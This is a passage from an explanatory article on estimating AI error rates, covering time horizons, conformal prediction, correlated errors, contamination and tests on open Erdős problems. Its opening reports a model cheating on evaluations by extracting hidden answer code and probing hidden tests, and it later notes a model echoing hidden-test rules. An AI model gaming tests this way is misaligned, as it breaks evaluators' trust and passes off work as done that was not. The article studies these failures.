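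This made the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

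| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants correct work, since a program that passes a test by copying the answer hasn't done the job. But this rule may understate what the model could have done without cheating. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and the interval from the remaining data extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

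On November 20, 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months.

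### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus argues that the premise of METR's chart is flawed, and criticises both its use of human time to measure difficulty and its 50% threshold. Researchers can test whether human time predicts an AI system's success. Nguyen and Fithian found that it does so well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but they cite weaker results for other kinds of task. METR itself found a low correlation on video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found that human time was a weak predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

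METR doesn't claim that one time horizon covers every kind of work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, with less robust data. The trends were similar but the horizons differed, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The similar trends support the claim of rapid progress, but because the horizons differ, a lawyer or a chemist can't use the software curve to estimate AI's error rate in their own field.

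Even for software, equal steps on the chart don't always represent equal progress. Because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this, their predictions on held-out tasks improved on all 12 of their scoring measures. They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's original ones, so the chart may be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where its hours are wrong.

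The human times are uncertain as well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post (ErnestScribbler, 2026), recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which made the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could be 7 or 37 hours. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, since an error that changes all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow.

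### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin quotes differences that the original paper acknowledges: a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

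Companies have begun to publish success rates on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The curve for Mythos Preview gives 76% to 85% for the shorter tasks and 64% to 76% for the longer ones, even though that model was several months older.

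Part of that gap may come from how people estimate task times. The professionals METR pays don't know the code they work on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone familiar with a project could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume that kind of familiarity, a two-hour task there might correspond to a 20-hour task at METR, where the curve gives 45%, close to OpenAI's 46%.

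The difference is harder to explain away at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates 80% horizons for real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with horizons on METR's scale that are 33 and 41 times as long. A tenfold correction for familiarity would still leave a gap of three to four times. However, Naam inferred the longer horizons from a general capability index rather than measuring them directly, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index.

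Epoch AI's experience also suggests that real work is harder than the tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

### The 50% threshold

A system that fails half the time is rarely good enough to work unsupervised. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are far shorter, but not a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. It also says the result would be more sensitive to broken tasks and small choices of method. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in a similar way, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

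The 50% horizon is sensible for comparing models, because a mixture of successes and failures gives the most information about where the curve lies. But a user who can tolerate one error in a hundred needs to know the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, and two similar trends can't be used to work out that length. The user would have to test the model on many short tasks.

### Several kinds of difficulty

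A curve that plots success rate against the time humans need also gives the same rate to all tasks of equal length, whatever skills they require. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The tasks may also have differed in length, but the wide range suggests that the kind of work matters.

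A *demand profile* rates a task on several abilities instead of one. Suppose that tasks require only knowledge and planning, and that a system must succeed at both. We can apply the formula from the mixed models to each ability separately and multiply the two probabilities. System C has a knowledge level of 4 and a planning level of 1, while System D has the opposite. One task demands knowledge at level 3 and planning at level 0, and the other demands the reverse:

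| | Knowledge task | Planning task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 53% | 12% | 33% |
| System D | 12% | 53% | 33% |

For System C on the knowledge task, both abilities exceed the demand by 1, so each has a 73% chance of being sufficient, and the chance that both are is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. If each system had only one number for ability and each task only one for difficulty, the two systems would look equally capable and the two tasks equally hard. The prediction would then be 33% in all four cases, which matches the average but none of the individual cases. Nguyen and Fithian say that time horizons can be trusted only if one number for each is enough, but their analysis assumes that it is.

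*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents ADeLe, a method that uses 18 scales, each with a written guide for deciding how much of an ability a question demands. The scales start at zero and have no upper limit, so harder questions can receive higher levels as AI systems improve. Combining the ratings of a test's questions with a system's results gives a profile of the system's abilities. A separate predictor, called an assessor, estimates the system's chance of success on a new question from the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess.

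A rater can apply ADeLe's guides to a question that no AI system has seen, whereas the mixed models can't estimate a question's difficulty until some systems have answered it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports high predictive power on unseen questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. The systems it tested date from early 2025 or before, so their ability profiles don't describe current models, although the demand ratings can still apply. A user who needs an error rate should also check the assessor's calibration on the new questions.

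A profile can't reveal a weakness in an ability that none of its scales covers. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

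## Estimating error rates on tasks unlike those tested

The invented assistant's 85% comes from 120 routine and 80 hard exam questions. A user's questions may come in a different mix, be harder than anything on the test, or be of a kind the test left out. A tester can adjust for a new mix with simple arithmetic and extend a curve to harder tasks. No tested rate applies to a new kind of task without a further assumption.

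### New mixes, harder tasks and new kinds of task

If 20% of a user's questions are routine and 80% are hard, the assistant's expected rate of correct conclusions is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

Statisticians call this *reweighting*. The result is less precise than the original 85% because it depends mainly on the 80 hard questions, and its 95% interval is about 67% to 83%. It also assumes that the assistant does as well on the user's hard questions as on those in the test.

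When the mix of cases changes, it isn't always clear what stays the same. Take a program that diagnoses an illness whenever a patient has a fever. At one clinic, half the patients are ill, and 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones have a fever, so the program is right 80% of the time. At a second clinic, 36% of patients have a fever, and nobody has checked who is ill. If patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be ill as at the first clinic, the program is right 83% of the time. If instead the illness is rarer, but ill and healthy patients each have fevers as often as at the first clinic, the program is right 72% of the time. The records from the two clinics fit both explanations. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly in both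 situations.

For harder tasks, a tester can extend a success curve like METR's beyond the tested range, assuming that it keeps its shape.

A new kind of task is more difficult. Suppose the assistant, tested only on exam questions, writes 100 legal opinions that nobody has marked. A short argument shows why its record can't settle how many are right:

1. The tester knows the questions, the assistant's answers and all its earlier results, but not the right answers to the new questions.
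2. For any number from 0 to 100, some set of right answers would make exactly that many of the opinions correct.
3. Everything the tester knows would be the same in each case.
4. The tester's evidence is therefore compatible with any error rate, unless an assumption connects the new questions to the old ones.

Garg and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited marked questions of the old kind and unlimited unmarked questions of the new kind aren't enough to determine the accuracy, unless some assumption fixes how the right answers depend on the questions. Step 2 also holds in mathematics, even though a theorem can't be true in one case and false in another, because the argument is about what the tester knows. A tester who doesn't know whether a statement is a theorem can't rule out either case.

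The earlier record is still relevant, and sometimes it limits the possible overall accuracy. If 30% of a workload is of an untested kind and the assistant gets 75% of the rest right, its overall accuracy must be between 52.5% and 82.5%.

### A guarantee for exchangeable cases

*Conformal prediction* uses results from marked cases to give a guarantee about a new case. Its main assumption is that the new case and the marked ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of any set of results. This holds if all the cases are drawn at random from the same pool.

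Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, uses the method to certify AI systems. The procedure needs *n* marked questions and a target, such as 90%:

1. Ask the system each question ten times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and rank them from most to least common.
2. Record the position of the right answer in each ranking.
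3. Multiply *n* + 1 by the target, round up to get *k*, and find the *k*-th smallest position.
4. For a new question, give that many answers from the top of the ranking.

The resulting set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right answer. If the cases are exchangeable, the new question is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 positions in the ordering, so it has at least a *k*/(*n* + 1) chance of being among the *k* lowest.

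Imagine that the assistant's 170 right answers were each the most common of ten, and that the right answers to the other 30 questions were further down or missing:

| Position of the right answer | Routine | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114 | 56 | 170 |
| Second | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Missing | 1 | 5 | 6 |

For a 90% target, *k* is 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, rounded up to 181. The first position covers 170 questions and the first two cover 186, so the system should give two answers to each new question.

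The guarantee applies to questions from the same mix. If a user asks only hard questions, the two answers will include the right one about 68 times out of 80, or 85%, below the guaranteed 90%. With 20% routine and 80% hard questions, the figure is about 88%. A weighted version of the method fixes this by counting the hard questions more heavily, and here it would give three answers instead of two. But the tester needs to know how the mix has changed, and weighting can't correct for a kind of question that never appeared among the marked ones.

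Mouzouni lists three common ways to lose exchangeability: someone chooses especially hard test questions, the developer updates the system after the test, or someone picks new questions to exploit weaknesses that the test revealed. A method can still work reasonably well after losing its guarantee. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested its confidence estimates on new languages and subjects. One version beat the models' own word probabilities in each group of tests. Another had done well on familiar data but was worse than those probabilities when the type of mathematics changed.

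Mouzouni summarises each system with a *reliability level*, the number of questions on which the most common answer was right, divided by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of questions. The assistant's would be 170/201, or 84.6%. He describes this as a lower bound on the future rate, which is true only on average over many possible samples of questions. A lucky sample inflates the level just as it inflates the score. He also says 50 quick checks can be enough. With 42 right out of 50, the level would be 82%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

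In Mouzouni's tests, GPT-4.1 met the 90% target on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It reached only 79.2% on film recommendations and 70.7% on programming. On those two benchmarks, more than a fifth of the questions were not answered correctly in any run. In theory, the set of answers should be infinitely large in that case, but the procedure gave only two, so it no longer guaranteed 90%. The results for the exam benchmark MMLU conflict, with 83.8% in the main test and an average of 97.9% over 100 random divisions of the questions. Although the paper's title refers to agents, Mouzouni tested only single questions and answers, so the results don't show how well the certificate works for long, multi-step tasks.

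### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

When nobody has marked the new questions, a tester can look for signs of accuracy in the answers themselves. The simplest method is to average the system's stated confidence, which works if the system is well calibrated on them. The assistant's average confidence on its test is 89%, four points above its accuracy, but the gap may be larger on other tasks.

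Garg and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need calibrated confidence. The tester finds a confidence threshold for which the share of marked answers above it equals the share that are right. If a system is right 85% of the time, and 85% of its answers have a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If only 710 of 1,000 new answers are above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 71%. On image and text classifiers, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method assumes that the same threshold works for the new questions. If a system is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar subject, the estimate will be far too high. The method also needs finely graded confidence. The assistant uses only 95% and 75%, so the share of answers at or above any threshold in that range is either 70% or 100%, and neither matches its 85% accuracy.

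Another approach compares several models. When researchers plot models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data, the points often fall close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that the share of cases on which two models agree tends to follow the same line, so a tester can estimate the line from agreement, without knowing any right answers. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of the old questions and 80% of the new ones, while another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. A model with 85% accuracy on the old questions should then get about 72.5% on the new ones, because that point lies on the line through the other two.

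*Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't claim the pattern is universal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data for many uses. A tester can check whether the agreement rates fall on a line, but has to assume accuracy falls on the same line.

Tests on language models show that such signals can be useful, at least for tasks similar to those tested. *Operadic consistency* (2026) measured how consistently models answer questions with several steps. Given the consistency and accuracy of 11 models on a dataset, it predicted the accuracy of a twelfth to within about three points on average. But it predicted a new model's accuracy on questions that already had answers, which is much easier than predicting accuracy on a new kind of question. *Predicting Language Models' Success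 at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied widely across 316 prediction tasks based on tables of data, and that the spread of a model's predictions on unlabeled cases was a strong signal of how well it would do.

Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tested only whether methods that work without labeled data can rank domains by a model's accuracy (*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*). The domains were 15 cities, represented by tweets, and 15 product categories, represented by reviews. Using language models to predict another system's errors gave better rankings than measuring how much the texts differed. The rankings were more reliable when the true differences in accuracy were large and when the predicted errors matched the system's real ones. Several existing methods gave unstable rankings even where their estimates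 correlated well with accuracy.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement is good evidence only if wrong answers tend to differ. A model's agreement with itself can be badly misleading, as it is with System A. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from the GPT-4.1 family for a graduate course, with 50 answers per question in each run. In 77% of GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate. These models are old, but the result shows that training can make answers more repeatable without making them more accurate.

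Agreement between models from different developers is more promising. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models solve each problem independently, then used their most common answer to choose among 12 candidate answers from one model. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, this picked the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 candidates.

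Liu also calculates the limit of the method, which is the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. If there are *M* models, *p* is the chance that a model gets a given question right, and *s* is the chance that a wrong model picks the most tempting wrong answer, that limit is

*s*^*M* × average of (1 − *p*)^*M* over all questions

If three models are each wrong 30% of the time and *s* is one half, the result is 0.5³ × 0.3³, or about 0.3%, when all the questions are equally hard. If the models always fail on the same 30% of questions, the result is 0.5³ × 0.3, or 3.75%, which is 11 times as high. No measure of agreement can detect these errors, because the models are unanimous.

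Liu measured a rate of zero on the AIME problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. He attributes the last figure to the ten-option format, which limits the number of possible wrong answers. But GPQA has only four options and a much lower rate, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

Other studies have found even more overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine model graders were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by Kish's formula the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average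 correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that graders from different companies were about as correlated as graders from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Bad answer keys may explain some of this, since two good models will give the same "wrong" answer whenever the key is wrong. Still, agreement among five leading models on an unfamiliar kind of question is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent opinions.

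### Fresh questions and familiar ones

Writing new questions and marking the model's answers is a more direct test. It also shows how much of a published score comes from *contamination*, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,000 new problems in the style of the benchmark GSM8K. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems word for word tended to have larger drops.

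A drop in score can also mean that the new questions are harder. *CoEval* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of difficulty from that of memorization. It trained a very small model to memorize 200 public science questions, then tested it on 100 new ones. The model scored 100% on the memorized questions and 74% on the new ones, a drop of 26 points. Before this training, the model already scored about 10 points lower on the new set, so only about 16 points of the drop came from memorization.

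More recent results vary a great deal:

| Study | Comparison | Change on fresh or altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *VeRA* (2026) | AIME 2024 problems and new versions, 16 models | 12.8 or 15.1 points lower |
| *VeRA* (2026) | AIME 2025 problems and new versions, 16 models | 6.9 or 6.3 points lower |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) | 89 coding tasks and altered versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.3 points lower |
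| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) | The same tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 15.8 points lower |

*VeRA* (2026) created new versions of existing problems by changing the inputs but keeping the calculation the same. The two figures in each row are for versions written by Gemini 3 Pro and by Claude Opus 4.6. The larger drop on the older competition is consistent with contamination, since its problems had been public for longer. On another benchmark in the study, the average rose by only 0.35 points, so new inputs don't always make problems harder.

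The coding tasks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) had altered requirements or starting code, which may have made some of them harder. More direct evidence came from another benchmark, where Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules from hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. For example, when asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the model listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. Standard vocal ranges appear in music textbooks, so this example is weaker evidence than an arbitrary rule would be.

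*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also examined base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After answering one programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four, including a misspelling of "example". Overall, it reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark's 164 problems with their solutions. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered the model's average score across 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and its rank among four models from first to last.

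That adjusted score is deliberately strict, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. On HumanEval, the score fell from 100% to 3.7% because the model had reproduced all but 6 of the 164 problems. It solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the reproduced problems and 86% of the others. This six-point difference is a better guide to the effect of memorization than the 74-point drop in the adjusted score. It may still understate the effect, because the model could have seen problems it didn't reproduce.

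*From Small to Large* (2026) found that 12 models scored 7.4 points higher on medical multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on those they couldn't. Without the answer options, the gap was 14.5 points. The questions they could reconstruct may also cover better-known facts, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

Researchers can also compare a model's performance on material from before and after its training data ends, because it can't have memorized anything published later. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that three leading models of that year scored lower on newer problems, but couldn't tell whether this was due to contamination of the older problems or the greater difficulty of the newer ones. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), forecasting accuracy was up to 0.26 higher for events that happened before a model's training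 data ended. Large commercial models led locally run ones by 35.8% on all questions, but by only 8.9% on questions whose answers the models couldn't have seen. By contrast, *FIRE-Bench* (2026) gave agents 40 tasks that involved rediscovering published scientific findings and found no consistent advantage for older findings after accounting for difficulty, though with so few tasks it could have missed a moderate effect.

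Accuracy may therefore drop by anywhere from nothing to about 15 points when a user's questions are new but similar to those in a public benchmark. These studies provide little evidence about new kinds of task, because they tested new problems of the same kind as the benchmark's, such as competition problems.

### Questions whose answers nobody can check

A tester who doesn't know the right answers can still show that some of a system's answers are wrong by finding contradictions among them. For example, the tester can ask whether a large number is prime, and separately whether it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If the system answers yes to both, at least one answer is wrong.

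Now take *N* pairs of equivalent questions, with every question in only one pair. If the answers are incompatible in a share *c* of the pairs, there are at least *cN* wrong answers among the 2*N*, so the error rate is at least

*cN* / 2*N* = *c*/2

If 60 of 500 pairs contain a contradiction, *c* is 12% and at least 60 of the 1,000 answers, or 6%, are wrong. Larger groups can reveal more errors. If a system answers five versions of a yes-or-no question with three yeses and two noes, at least two of the answers are wrong, and three are wrong if the true answer is no.

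The bound is only a minimum, so a low bound does not show that the error rate is low. A system that gives the same wrong answer to both questions in every pair has no contradictions and an error rate of 100%. Training a system to be consistent could therefore lower the bound without making more of its answers right. The tester also has to be sure that the questions in each pair are equivalent, which can be difficult in fields such as law.

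To support trust in answers that nobody can check, a user needs some version of this argument:

1. The system has a high rate of correct conclusions on checkable questions.
2. It answers uncheckable questions with the same methods.
3. The uncheckable questions are no harder for those methods.
4. Whether people can check an answer has no other effect on how likely the system is to get it right.
5. The system therefore has a similarly high rate on the uncheckable questions.

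Tests can establish premise 1. Premise 3 is often doubtful, because difficulty is what makes many questions uncheckable. Premise 4 seems reasonable at first, since a calculator is no less accurate when nobody else knows the answer, and a language model might be expected to be the same.

The difference is that language models learn from feedback, and developers can give reliable feedback mainly where they can check the answers. A developer can reward a model for millions of correct solutions in mathematics and programming, but has no comparable supply of verified answers about, for example, the long-term effects of a policy. The model may therefore have learned good methods only in fields where answers can be checked, which would make premise 2 false as well. It may even have learned to produce merely convincing answers wherever its graders couldn't tell them from correct ones.

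A developer can test this objection by withholding feedback during training in a field where answers can be checked, then measuring the system's accuracy against the known answers. If the system gets 85% right in fields with feedback and 80% in the field without it, and the questions are equally difficult, then the missing feedback lowered accuracy by an estimated five points.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did something close to this. It trained Llama models without the correct labels, using labels produced from the models themselves, and compared them with models trained on the correct ones:

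| Task | Trained on correct labels | Trained without them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Gender prediction | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Withholding the labels lowered scores by only about one point on each task. But the researchers withheld them only in the final stage of training. The models had already trained on huge amounts of text, much of it presumably written by people who had checked their mathematics and facts. The experiment suggests that a model can apply what it has already learned without further correct answers, but it doesn't show how well a model would do in a field where nobody has ever had reliable answers.

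Lee and Lee's results are less encouraging, because rewarding Qwen3-8B for right answers in mathematics didn't make it more accurate on unfamiliar tasks. Feedback in one field may therefore do little to improve accuracy in others, at least in a model this small.

Withholding feedback in several fields would give a better estimate than withholding it in just one. If accuracy dropped by two or three points in every field, it would be reasonable to guess that it drops by a similar amount on uncheckable questions. If the drop ranged from zero to 20 points, accuracy on checkable questions would be a much less reliable guide to accuracy in any other field. Either way, the user has to assume that the uncheckable field resembles the ones in the experiment. People can eventually test that assumption for some questions, because a forecast can be checked once its date arrives, and a conjecture once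 someone proves or refutes it.

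## A test on open problems in mathematics

Mathematics already allows a check of this kind. AI systems have begun to attempt problems that no person has solved, and specialists can read the resulting proofs, while a program such as Lean can check formal versions. A good record on older questions may not carry over to open problems. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's model Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Shurui Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Five months later, Google DeepMind ran a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think on 700 problems listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its most promising answers and found that 6.5% correctly answered the intended question.

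### Open problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed the 700 problems. Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems on erdosproblems.com and marks them as open or solved. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

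Finding those papers was useful, but ten successful literature searches are very weak evidence about the ability to prove theorems. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on the site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the 1,105 listed problems had this label.

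More careful lists also include problems that have already been solved, though fewer. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped one problem after a second review because the answer was already in the literature. A correct answer to a supposedly open problem may therefore be partly recall.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened when they ran the agent, called Aletheia, on every problem then marked open. Because they used the whole list, nobody could pick the problems that suited the agent. Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary language, and 212 of its 700 answers came back as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then quickly removed the clearly wrong ones. Specialists studied the 27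 that remained. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended. The other 200 came out as follows:

| Result | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the 50 answers in the middle row resulted from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for instance, has more than one standard meaning, and Aletheia wasn't given the conventions that Bloom's site follows. In other cases, the website or Erdős had stated the problem wrongly. The listing for problem 75 matched Erdős's paper, but the paper's wording was flawed. A Lean check wouldn't have caught these mismatches.

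Feng and colleagues divide the 13 meaningfully correct answers into four categories:

- Two were the first known solutions to a whole problem.
- Three were the first known solutions to one part of a problem.
- Three were correct solutions that Aletheia seems to have worked out itself, but that people later found in the literature.
- Five identified a solution that someone had already published.

Only the first two categories count as new mathematics, which leaves five results. The count fell from nine as the team and outside experts searched the literature, which took more work than checking the proofs. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered one problem, though its authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős's. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and they think it quite possible that people had found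 all of them before without bothering to publish.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, explains why dividing 13 by 700 doesn't show that Aletheia proves 1.9% of open problems. The 13 include published solutions that Aletheia only located, and the 700 were labelled open on a website, but nobody had separately confirmed that they were. Counting only the five new results gives 0.7%, but that isn't quite a success rate either, because nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia's own checker rejected, and some of them may have been right.

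That checker's specificity was at most 78%. If all 488 answers it rejected were wrong, it correctly rejected 488 of 625 wrong answers, which is 78%. If some of the 488 were right, its specificity was lower. The invented grader, with a specificity of 80%, had the same problem when right answers were rare, and most of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### First Proof

Nobody knows whether a given Erdős problem is feasible to solve, so a model's failure on one is hard to interpret. First Proof avoids this difficulty by using problems that have already been solved. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems that they had solved in their own research. They had never published the proofs, so no model could have been trained on them.

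In the organizers' trials, AI systems gave confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. A reader would have had no warning of which eight to distrust.

Two laboratories then tried their research systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems. According to Liu's notes, experts judged about five of its solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. Luck could explain part of the large difference between these results and two out of ten, because the Wilson intervals are wide with so few problems. The interval for five out of ten runs from 24% to 76%, and for two out of ten from 6% to 51%.

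*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises a second round with ten new problems. This time the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and received 39 of a possible 40 submissions. Thirty expert referees reviewed the submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. The referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof.

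Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. This figure combines the results of all four systems, so it doesn't show that any one system solved 70% of the problems. At least 7 of the 39 submissions (18%) must have passed, but the true share could be much higher.

Proofs are also harder to grade when they address research problems. Liu reports tests of OSVerify, a program he helped develop, in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another judges whether they are real. The tests used deliberately weak models and allowed the program to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. Under that limit, the best version caught 89.6% of invalid proofs on problems from the Putnam, a university competition, but only 62.3% on First Proof problems. The First Proof set had 59 invalid proofs and 35 valid ones. A grader that passed 95% of the valid proofs and missed 37.7% of the invalid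 ones would accept about 33 valid proofs and 22 invalid ones, so about two in five accepted proofs would be wrong. A tester who assumed the grader's error rate on competition problems would badly underestimate that share.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a test on open problems in which nobody could report only the successes. They call the solutions that companies announce "a numerator without a denominator". Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems open there in August 2026. He picked the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most of Aletheia's successes, by contrast, were on easy, half-forgotten problems.

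Each model had to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. It had one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time, no internet connection and no human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because it had cost $405 at Astra's real prices. The software had tracked spending using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's.

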